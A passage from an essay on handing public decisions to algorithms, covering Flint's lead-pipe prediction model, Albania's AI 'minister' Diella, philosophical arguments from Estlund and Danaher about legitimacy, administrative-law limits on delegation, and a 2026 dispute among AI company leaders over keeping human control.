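4. The researchers add everything the crews found to the data and run the program again.

Like the New York bail program, the Flint model combined many small decision trees. A further calculation adjusted the estimates by voting precinct. Where crews had checked only a few homes, it pulled the precinct's estimate toward the city average, so that finding three lead pipes in a row would not make the whole precinct look certain to have them.

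The inspections in step 2 were necessary because the early data was misleading. Crews had gone where they expected lead, mostly in three neighborhoods, and had found it at 165 of the first 171 homes. A program that learned only from those homes would have predicted lead almost everywhere. The researchers had crews check homes across the city with a hydrovac, a truck that loosens soil with a jet of water and sucks it out of a small hole. A hydrovac inspection could cost as little as $250, while a full excavation that found only copper cost $2,500. The bail researchers had a similar gap in their data on jailed defendants, but no comparable test could fill it.

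The city followed the model only in part. Abernethy and his coauthors had wide discretion over the inspections but less influence on which homes got new pipes, because those decisions were more political. In 2016 and 2017, crews found a pipe that needed replacing on 81% of their replacement visits. In a simulation on the same homes, following the model throughout raised this to 98% and cut the cost of each replacement by about 11%.

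### What happened without it

At the end of 2017 the city hired AECOM, a large engineering firm, to speed up the work, and AECOM did not use the model's predictions. Route Fifty's *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (2019) reports that crews checked 8,833 homes in 2017 and replaced lead pipes at 6,228 of them. In 2018, up to mid-December, they checked 10,531 and found lead at 1,567.

If a share *r* of digs finds lead, replacing *N* lead pipes takes *N*/*r* digs. The table shows this number for 100 lead pipes. The 2019 figures date from after the city returned to the model. They come from a local news report quoted in *MLive*, a post by BlueConduit, the company that two of the researchers founded.

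| Homes checked | Share with lead | Digs to replace 100 lead pipes |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, with the model | 70.5% | 142 |
| 2018, without the model | 14.9% | 672 |
| 2019, on the model's priority list | 64% | 156 |
| 2019, not on the list | 3% | 3,333 |

According to Webb and colleagues, contractors got $5,000 for replacing a pipe and $3,000 for a dig that found copper. At those prices, 100 replacements would cost about $625,000 at the 2017 hit rate and $2.2 million at the 2018 hit rate, if every dig was a full excavation.

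Dropping the model explains only part of the fall. The 2017 crews had worked in the areas with the most lead, so some decline was likely, and the city had fewer lead pipes than early estimates suggested. But plenty of lead remained where the model predicted it. From January to August 2018, crews dug at 163 homes in the Fifth Ward, in the old core of the city, and found lead at 156. They dug at 1,220 homes in the Second Ward and found it at 46.

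The model's probabilities were too high in some places. In one precinct it predicted lead at 14% of homes, and 417 digs found practically none. Such errors are less of a problem for a crew deciding where to dig next, because it mainly needs to know which homes are more likely than others to have lead.

### Why the city dropped it

A bad handover is part of the explanation. AECOM signed its contract three months late and never overlapped with the earlier team. Its project manager, Alan Wong, said the company had only a "heat map" of the city. Eric Schwartz, one of the researchers, said his team had offered a database with a probability for every address, and that Wong had not answered five of his emails.

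Politics also played a part. Mayor Karen Weaver asked for work in every ward, and Wong said the administration did not want to explain to a council member why their district had none. Residents complained that crews had done a neighbor's house and skipped theirs, so the city began digging at every house on selected blocks. Wong said managers would otherwise have had to tell people to trust a computer model, and "the citizens are just not going to trust that".

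A resident could reasonably distrust the city's prediction even if the model was excellent, because she would hear it from the same government that had dismissed her complaints about the water. To believe that her pipe was probably copper, she would have to trust both the researchers' methods and the city to report the results honestly. Weaver later said that people distrusted the government more than the model.

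But some residents wanted the model back. Arthur Woodson told the city council that it should have been using the model all along and complained, "Not one time have we been able to speak to AECOM," Water Online (2019) reports. A local group of pastors and a resident, Melissa Mays, had sued the city and state over the water, together with the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, and the American Civil Liberties Union of Michigan. They also pressed for faster removal of the lead.

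Human control did not make the decisions easier to explain. The researchers could say which features of a home predicted lead, but an NRDC lawyer complained in 2018 that the city could not explain how it was choosing where to dig. Weaver answered to voters for the program, and the city answered to a federal court enforcing a 2017 settlement of the lawsuit. The plaintiffs could object there, but only after crews had dug thousands of holes in the wrong places.

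### Keeping the model with a fairer process

In February 2019, the city agreed to return to the model. Under the agreement, it would first dig at up to 5,200 addresses with the highest probabilities, with limited exceptions, and report its progress monthly (Informed Infrastructure, *Flint Safe Water Case Update*). NRDC's *Settlement Agreement in Safe Water Lawsuit Amended to Improve Lead Pipe Removal* (2019) explained to residents that the model used a home's age, value and location, and that the city planned to dig at all the remaining homes afterwards.

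The city could have offered these terms in 2018. A resident far down the list would have known why she was there and that her turn would come, and a court could have held the city to its promise. The city could also have let her correct the prediction and move up by sending in a photograph of a lead pipe, since part of the service line is visible in the basement. It could have checked some low-ranked homes at random and published the results, which would have tested the model in public and given the researchers better data.

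It is unclear whether this would have satisfied people. The 2019 agreement shows that a city can combine the model with public commitments and outside enforcement, but not that residents came to trust the city or the model. Reaching the agreement also took a lawsuit and, according to Route Fifty, a threat by the state to suspend payments. Still, most of what residents had asked for was compatible with using the model. They wanted to know that the city would not skip their homes, and it can rank homes without skipping any.

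### Digging at every home

Weaver also responded to distrust by promising a full excavation at every home with an active water account. She had good reason to, because in 2018 crews discovered that some pipes that looked like copper through a small hydrovac hole also contained lead. According to Michigan Public's *In Flint, algorithm predicts lead pipe locations as replacement work continues* (2019), Schwartz himself supported checking every line as long as the model set the order.

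The order in which crews dig makes a large difference even if they eventually dig everywhere. Suppose 200 of 1,000 homes have lead pipes and crews can dig at 100 homes a week, so the job takes ten weeks in any order. If they choose homes at random, households wait five weeks on average. If a perfect ranking sends them to the lead pipes first, households with lead wait an average of one week to have it removed, four weeks less than with random digging, while households with copper wait an average of six weeks for reassurance, one week more.

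A real model will put a few lead pipes near the bottom of the list, and those households will wait longer than they would under a random order. If the city stopped digging before it reached the end of the list, those households would keep their lead pipes indefinitely. The 3% rate at other homes in 2019 shows this was a real risk. A resident therefore had a strong reason to object to the model deciding whether to check her pipe, and much less reason to object to it deciding when.

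A federal judge, David Lawson, relied on the same distinction when the city tried to skip 180 homes in two neighborhoods because it thought they were too new to have lead pipes. His *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Fourth Motion to Enforce Settlement Agreement* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2020) required the city to dig there anyway. Lawson wrote that the likelihood of finding lead "addresses only the question of priority". The city's records were full of gaps and assumptions, while the model predicted lead or galvanized steel at 48 of the homes, which gave residents evidence against the city's guess.

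Crews inspected the last service line on July 31, 2026. WVPE's *End of the Line* (2026) reports that they dug at about 31,930 addresses, replaced 11,600 lead lines, cut and capped 1,380, and found that 18,950 lines were copper throughout. So they found nothing to replace in about 59% of the digs. The city also shut off water to properties whose owners refused an inspection, and some of those owners may have been the people who trusted the city least.

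The work was due to finish in 2020, but the year without the model caused only part of the delay. NBC Palm Springs' *Flint Replaces All Active Lead Water Lines After Decade-Long Effort* (2026) mentions a later change of engineering firms and trouble getting access to private property, and the pandemic stopped work for a time. According to Route Fifty's article, continuing the 2017 method might have removed nearly all the remaining lead during 2018. Schwartz estimated in a court filing that about 5,000 to 6,100 homes still had hazardous lines, though in April 2019 he put the number at 2,000 to 2,500. Even by the lower estimate, many families waited at least another year.

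It is harder to say how much that year harmed them. Flint's water has met federal limits since July 2016, according to *Flint water enters 10th year of lead testing compliance*, a statement from EGLE, Michigan's environment agency. But the test uses the level that 90% of samples fall at or below, so meeting the limits doesn't show that a particular family's water is safe. Michigan Public's *The decade long effort to replace Flint's lead service lines is complete* (2026) reports that many residents still doubt their water is safe, even after the pipes were replaced.

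### A pipe and a person

Huq uses Flint to argue against a right to a human decision, and the case supports the argument well because people were harmed when Flint stopped using the model. But decisions about pipes are easier to leave to a prediction than decisions about defendants or pupils. Whether a pipe is lead or copper doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of the household, and a crew can check by digging. There is no comparable way to check what sentence Eric Loomis deserved, or what he would have done on probation.

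Nobody is blamed for the prediction's result, either. Amira could object that her grade depended on other pupils' results, because a grade is supposed to record her own work. A homeowner has no similar complaint if the model uses the age of her house and the pipes next door to predict whether her pipe is lead. Nobody thinks less of her for having a lead pipe, and she gains from a correct prediction. Her character and conduct are irrelevant, so a human doesn't need to consider them.

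If the model made no errors and everyone knew it, the city would have no reason to dig up copper pipes, and most of the objections would disappear. But if residents couldn't know the model was perfect, they could still reasonably ask the city to dig, because they couldn't tell a correct prediction from a false assurance.

Even with perfect knowledge of every pipe, someone would have to decide whose street came first. The goal of the procedure in *ActiveRemediation* was to replace as many hazardous pipes as possible within a budget, which is sensible but not the only possible goal. Michael McDaniel, who ran the program until AECOM took over, also considered which homes had children under 5 or adults over 70. Suppose a healthy middle-aged couple lives in a house with a 90% chance of lead, and a baby lives in one with a 60% chance. The crew should go to the baby's house first if protecting the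 baby matters more than 1.5 times as much as protecting the couple. The model supplies the probabilities, but digging up pipes can't reveal how much more the baby's safety should count.

Dividing the work fairly between neighborhoods raises a similar question. McDaniel planned to replace 600 lead pipes in each of ten small zones. AECOM drew ten zones spread across the whole city and initially assigned 600 addresses to each. McDaniel's plan equalized the number of pipes replaced in each zone, while AECOM's equalized the number of visits. Council members might prefer equal visits because every ward would see crews at work. People with lead pipes had a better reason to prefer McDaniel's plan, and the city should have had to defend its choice to them before digging started.

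## Handing the decisions of government to AI

Flint's model estimated which homes had lead pipes, but people still had to decide whose street came first. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, proposed a much larger role for AI. He presented a system called Diella as the cabinet member in charge of public procurement, the process by which the state chooses who builds its roads and supplies its hospitals.

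### Albania's virtual minister

Diella started in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped people use e-Albania, the government's website for official documents and services. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) developed it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (El País, Uruguay). Rama promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption", Tirana Times (2025) reported. According to Firstpost, he planned to move the awarding of contracts from the ministries to the AI step by step, so that officials could not favor their friends.

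A year later, it was still unclear what Diella did in tenders. The head of the procurement agency, Reida Kashta, told the investigative network BIRN that the project was still in development and that officials had only just finished writing its technical specifications. An IT expert quoted by Shehu (2026), in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, knew of no public evidence that the chatbot had become an independent decision-maker. (The court case in that title concerns the avatar's face and voice, which belong to the actor Anila Bisha. She says she licensed them only for the chatbot.)

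Prosecutors accused senior officials at AKSHI of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders. The accusations are unproven, but they point to a weakness in the plan, since even if nobody can bribe the program, someone could still bribe the people who give it instructions.

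Suppose a town wants a new school roof and scores each bid out of 100 for price and for quality. Firm A gets 100 for price and 60 for quality, while Firm B gets 80 and 95. If price counts for 70% of the total, A wins by 88 to 84.5. If price and quality count equally, B wins by 87.5 to 80. Firm B could therefore win by bribing whoever sets the weights, without bribing the program. Honest people can also disagree about the weights, and a program that adds up the scores correctly doesn't settle that disagreement.

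### Who answers for Diella

Two presidential decrees made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella, the "virtual minister". Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* reports that he therefore used his own speaking time when the government showed parliament a video speech by the avatar. Opposition members banged on their desks, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes.

Thirty-nine members of the opposition Democratic Party then asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the relevant parts of the decrees. They argued that the president had created a kind of ministry that the constitution doesn't provide for. The court rejected their request in October 2026 and published its reasons in November, according to 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026).

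The court did not decide whether a machine can be a minister, because it found that Diella had not become one. The decrees gave a task to one person, the prime minister, and did not lay down general rules that the court could review. Diella was a software platform that had no legal personality and could not act independently. ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* stresses that the ruling did not confirm that the appointment was constitutional. Two judges dissented, arguing that a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility, and that calling a program a minister cannot be dismissed as a matter of image.

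The majority still set limits on AI in government. They wrote that a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a power that the law gives to an official. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports that the official who holds the power stays responsible for whatever they do through AI, and that institutions must be able to suspend a system if someone may have tampered with its data.

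In principle, this gives a firm that loses a tender somebody to confront, but El País reports that the government never named a particular person as legally responsible for Diella's decisions. Rama is responsible for the system as a whole, which Tasioulas distinguished from a judge's responsibility for one ruling. Two Albanian civil society groups, KShH and SCiDEV (2025), also found that the government had introduced Diella without a clear legal basis.

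If Diella worked as promised and always picked the bid that the rules favored, a losing firm could not rightly claim that it deserved to win under those rules. But citizens could still ask who had given a program this power and how they could take it back.

### Knowing better and being in charge

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund argues that knowing which political decisions are better doesn't by itself give anyone the right to rule. He grants supporters of expert rule that decisions can be better or worse by standards that don't depend on who made them, and that some people know more than others about what those standards require. Your doctor may know what you should eat for dinner, but she has no right to order you to eat it. Estlund calls the step from knowledge to authority the expert/boss fallacy.

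Something else has to supply the authority. Estlund's requirement is that nobody has authority over others without a justification that is acceptable to all qualified points of view. "Qualified" excludes views that are crazy or vicious, such as the view that one race should rule the others. The people who hold qualified views needn't actually have accepted the justification, but it must not depend on claims they could reasonably reject. His argument against rule by experts then runs roughly as follows:

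1. Political authority needs a justification that is acceptable to all qualified points of view.
2. Qualified points of view disagree about who the political experts are.
3. Therefore no group has authority because of its expertise, even if it really does know best.

Suppose a program has advised a small country for ten years, and its advice has nearly always turned out better than the ministers' own plans. Its supporters propose to let it govern. They could say that the second step no longer holds, because the program's record is public and anyone can check it. They would be right about the parts of the record that no reasonable person disputes, such as whether a bridge stayed up or a vaccine arrived on time.

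The rest of the record is harder to agree on. If the program recommends closing the town library to pay for dental care, its forecasts of how many people will use each service may be excellent. But they don't settle whether the town should prefer dental care to a library, and someone who would keep the library will not count its closure as a success. The program can have a superb record only by a standard that some qualified people reject. Cox's normative uncertainty raises a similar problem for a single decision-maker, but Estlund's objection would remain even if the program were certain which standard was right, and correct.

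Estlund argues that even if education improves judgment, university graduates shouldn't get extra votes for it, because they may also share biases that do more harm than their education does good. He thinks a citizen can reasonably suspect this even if she can't identify the biases. An AI trained by one company to make government decisions could have such biases too. Extensive testing would make the suspicion less reasonable, though testers can only look for biases they have thought of.

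A machine that ruled over all citizens alike would be easier to accept than a class of human experts in one respect, because it would not rank citizens against each other. Giving graduates more votes implies that everyone else's judgment counts for less. But somebody has to train the machine, run it and decide when to update it, and those people, who in Albania would have been the staff of AKSHI, would have more power than their neighbors.

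Supporters of rule by AI might borrow one of Estlund's own examples, but it is a weak basis for governing a country. After a plane crash, a flight attendant orders a passenger to help the injured. Estlund thinks she has authority over him even if he never agreed to it, because it would be wrong of him to refuse. If a program would save thousands of lives, perhaps refusing its rule is equally wrong. This argument might justify letting a program direct ambulances for a few days after an earthquake, when everyone agrees on what needs doing. Governing a country is different because it has no fixed end and consists largely of choices about which qualified people disagree.

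### The threat of algocracy

Estlund worried about rule by people who know better. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), John Danaher adapted that worry to computers. "Algocracy" is his word for a system in which algorithms structure and constrain how public decisions are made. He argued that legitimate procedures must allow people to take part in them and understand them. As officials rely more on algorithms too complicated for people to follow, people become less able to do either, and the decisions lose legitimacy even if they get better.

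Danaher warns that programs can take over government decisions without anyone asking for that power, whereas an expert who wants to rule normally has to ask, so people can refuse. For example, a tax office buys a program to pick returns for audit, then another to set the penalties, and each purchase is sensible on its own. After some years, the officials can no longer say why the office treats one taxpayer differently from another, although nobody ever proposed that programs should run the tax system.

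Danaher considered two responses. People could resist the algorithms by keeping humans in control of the important decisions, but they would lose some of the benefits that made the algorithms attractive. Or they could accommodate the algorithms, for instance by having people review them, improving human minds, or giving citizens programs of their own as partners. He doubted that either response would work without sacrificing other things people value. A citizen who relied on her own program to check the government's would still have to trust her own.

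His argument about understanding is weaker now than in 2016, because language models can explain complicated decisions in plain terms. Those explanations may not reflect how the decisions were actually made, however. Ordinary government is also hard to understand, and few citizens could explain how their central bank sets interest rates.

The argument about taking part has held up better. A citizen may understand why a program closed the library and still have had no say in it. But taking part has to mean more than being consulted. A program could read a million public comments, respond to each one, and change its plans when a comment made a good point, which is far more than many governments do. The commenters would still lack voters' power to remove whoever ignored them.

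### People who are badly governed

Keeping humans in charge of government decisions may seem like a luxury to someone whose government is corrupt. Suppose a health ministry pays 25% too much for medicines because officials take a cut, so its €100 million budget buys only €80 million worth. A program that took no cut would buy a quarter more with the same money, and some of the patients who got the extra medicines would otherwise have died. It would be hard to justify the old arrangement to their families on the grounds that a human signed the contracts.

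The philosopher Jason Brennan generalizes this reply in *Against Democracy* (2016). A defendant has a serious complaint if the jury that convicted him ignored the evidence. Brennan argues that citizens have the same complaint against any government that takes their money or liberty through incompetent decisions. He holds that people have a right to competent government. This is a milder form of the better decision argument, applied to politics, because a competent decision need not be the best one.

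Estlund can accept much of this, because he thinks democracy's authority depends on more than fairness. A coin toss also gives everyone an equal chance, so he requires democratic procedures to do better than chance at finding good decisions, in a way that qualified people can recognize. A ministry that sells contracts to its friends has no justification that anyone could reasonably accept, so a corrupt official can't use Estlund's requirement to argue against handing the decisions to a machine.

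It also leaves open what should replace the official. An honest procurement office or stronger courts might serve the patients just as well, and where neither is likely, a program may be the best option they have. But a corrupt government would be the one to install it. People in Flint had doubted their city's predictions for a similar reason. If a government can't be trusted to choose a supplier, it may not be much better at choosing who writes the program, unless somebody outside the government can inspect the result.

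The patients' case is strongest for decisions like buying medicines, where nearly everybody wants the same thing. It is weaker for letting a program decide how much of the budget to spend on medicines.

### Voting to delegate

Estlund's requirement would seem to allow citizens to hand decisions to AI themselves. Many parliaments have already handed decisions to central bankers, telling them to keep inflation near a target such as 2% and forbidding ministers to interfere. The bankers are chosen for their expertise, but their authority comes from the legislature. If voters approved an AI procurement office on the same terms, the objection that nobody had put it in charge would fail, because the voters would have done so. A citizen who voted against it would be in the same position as anyone who loses an ordinary vote.

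She could also campaign to reverse the decision at the next election, which is part of what makes losing a vote acceptable. A vote to give a program power permanently would take that chance away from her and from people too young to vote. The philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person should not be free to sell himself into slavery, because he would be giving up the freedom that justified letting him choose. The comparison is imperfect, because a well-governed people are not slaves, but his point about giving up later choices still applies.

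A power can also become permanent without any law making it so. If a country closes its procurement office and lets a program award contracts for twenty years, parliament may still legally be able to repeal the arrangement, but by then nobody may know how to run a tender. To keep a real choice, a legislature would have to retain some trained officials and let them handle a share of the contracts, even if they did it slightly worse. Voters should be told what this would cost when they decide.

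Albanians had no such vote. Rama presented Diella as a minister after that year's election, and parliament then approved his cabinet as a whole.

### How much to hand over

"Handing over" decisions can mean at least four things. A program may advise an official who decides. It may carry out a task within limits that people have set. It may make decisions that take effect unless a person reverses them, or it may make decisions that nobody can reverse.

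Legislatures faced a related problem long before AI, when they gave power to agencies that knew more than they did and might not do what they wanted. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, draws on the rules American law developed for such delegation. He mainly considers whether AI should help write the rules for AI, but the conditions for delegation also apply to ordinary matters such as a road contract.

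A program that only gives advice can still in effect make the decision, if the official who follows it has no reason of her own. Estlund's objection doesn't apply to advice, because an adviser claims no authority. But an agency must still give the true reasons for what it did, and may not make up a respectable justification afterwards. If an official gives a road contract to a firm only because the program ranked it first, she has to say so, and the file has to show what the ranking was based on.

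When a law gives a program a limited task, the wording of the limits largely determines how much the program can decide. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide it. American courts have accepted principles as vague as "the public interest", which would hardly constrain a program, whereas "the lowest price among bids that meet these twelve requirements" would leave it little discretion. Courts also expect Congress to give very clear authorization before an agency settles a question of major importance. By the same logic, a law that lets a program buy asphalt should not be read as letting it decide whether the country needs more roads.

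When decisions take effect unless someone reverses them, people need to know about a decision in time to object, and the reviewer needs the power to change it. For example, a firm that narrowly loses a construction contract must get the reasons before the winner starts work. Caputo points out that courts can supervise agencies whose technical conclusions they can't judge. In "hard look" review, an American court checks whether the agency considered the evidence and gave reasons for its choice. People could supervise a program cleverer than themselves in much the same way, as long as the reasons it gave were the real basis for its decisions. Caputo suggests that research on how models work may one day let people check this more reliably than they can with human officials.

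The last kind of delegation includes both decisions that nobody can undo and power that nobody can withdraw. If a program opens a dam's floodgates in a sudden storm, nobody can undo that decision, but the water authority can switch the program off the next morning. The second case is much more serious. Administrative law has no conditions for it, because it rests on the assumption that the legislature can repeal the law that created an agency. Estlund's objection is also strongest here, since the program's power would no longer depend on anyone's continuing to authorize it.

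Some decisions may be too important to delegate fully, even where people can withdraw the delegation. Caputo's examples are rules on the military's use of autonomous AI and on how dangerous an AI system must be before it needs special precautions. He suggests that humans might make such rules themselves, or have AI make them under close human direction.

Albania's plans have moved down this scale. Rama first spoke of the AI awarding contracts. When he later announced a second system, Gjoni, he said the process would not be "closed off on Diella's screen", as he had first suggested it would be. Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created* reports that anyone with concerns would be able to check the process by hand. At most, this would make the AI's decisions subject to reversal, and only if the person who finds a mistake can get someone to correct it.

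### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies disagreed, at least in public, about how much to hand over to AI. On November 22, Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Earlier that month, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that offering people a cure for cancer on the condition that "you are going to lose all agency and control and voice in the future" would be "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*.

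Neither of them named Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Axios did so on November 25 in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026). Yeni Safak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* summarizes the central claim of the Axios report. Unnamed sources said that some Anthropic employees close to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, agree that people will hand over authority to superintelligent AI and should do so safely instead of fighting to keep control. The critics feared that people would gradually lose their free will by giving up one decision after another.

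The employees' own arguments are not public. Someone who held the view could reason that companies and countries using a superintelligent system will outcompete those that don't, so some transfer of power is coming anyway, and a planned one would be safer than an unplanned one. They could add that people would be better off, and badly governed people often would be. Even if the prediction about competition is correct, it doesn't show that anyone ought to welcome the result, and it might equally be a reason for countries to agree on limits.

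Anthropic disputed the report. A spokesperson said that Amodei had repeatedly called for human control of AI and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei wrote that it was "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces much of his post. He argued that defenders of autocracy have claimed for thousands of years that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. He doubted this, but said that even if it were true, people should not trade legitimacy and self-determination for efficiency or security. He said this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI".

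This is close to Estlund's position because it grants, for the sake of argument, that the ruler decides better but still denies the ruler the right to rule. Amodei also distinguished AI that governs a society from AI that does a particular job, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, and thought the Axios article had confused the two.

Axios had cited his earlier remarks, and Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026) reports that Axios stood by its story. In a New York Times interview that February, he had said that where lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In late 2024 he had predicted that AI systems "will be the leaders" and would give orders to humans. His reply didn't address these remarks. They don't strictly contradict it, since predicting that AI will lead is different from recommending it, and a life-critical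 task can be as limited as controlling a car's brakes. But a reader could fairly ask which decisions he would turn over to AI.

That line is hard to draw by asking whether something is a job or a part of government. A program that sets the dose of a drug for a patient in intensive care is doing a job. If it also decides which of two patients gets the last bed, it is applying a policy about whose life comes first, which somebody must have chosen. Wang and Altman's statements don't settle the matter either, since hardly anyone favors losing "all agency" and neither statement covers whether an AI may run a hospital's admissions if the hospital can switch it off.

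Amodei complained that some heads of AI companies repeat that AI "should be just a tool" without building their products any differently. All three men sell AI that does more of its users' work each year, so what they build may be better evidence of their views than what they post. Anthropic stated in its IPO filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September, and that each version speeds up work on the next. Amodei has said that he doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive models entirely on its own, and that people may want to limit this. Like Danaher's tax officials, an engineer who approves nearly all of a program's code can still refuse, provided she understands the code well enough to know when she should.
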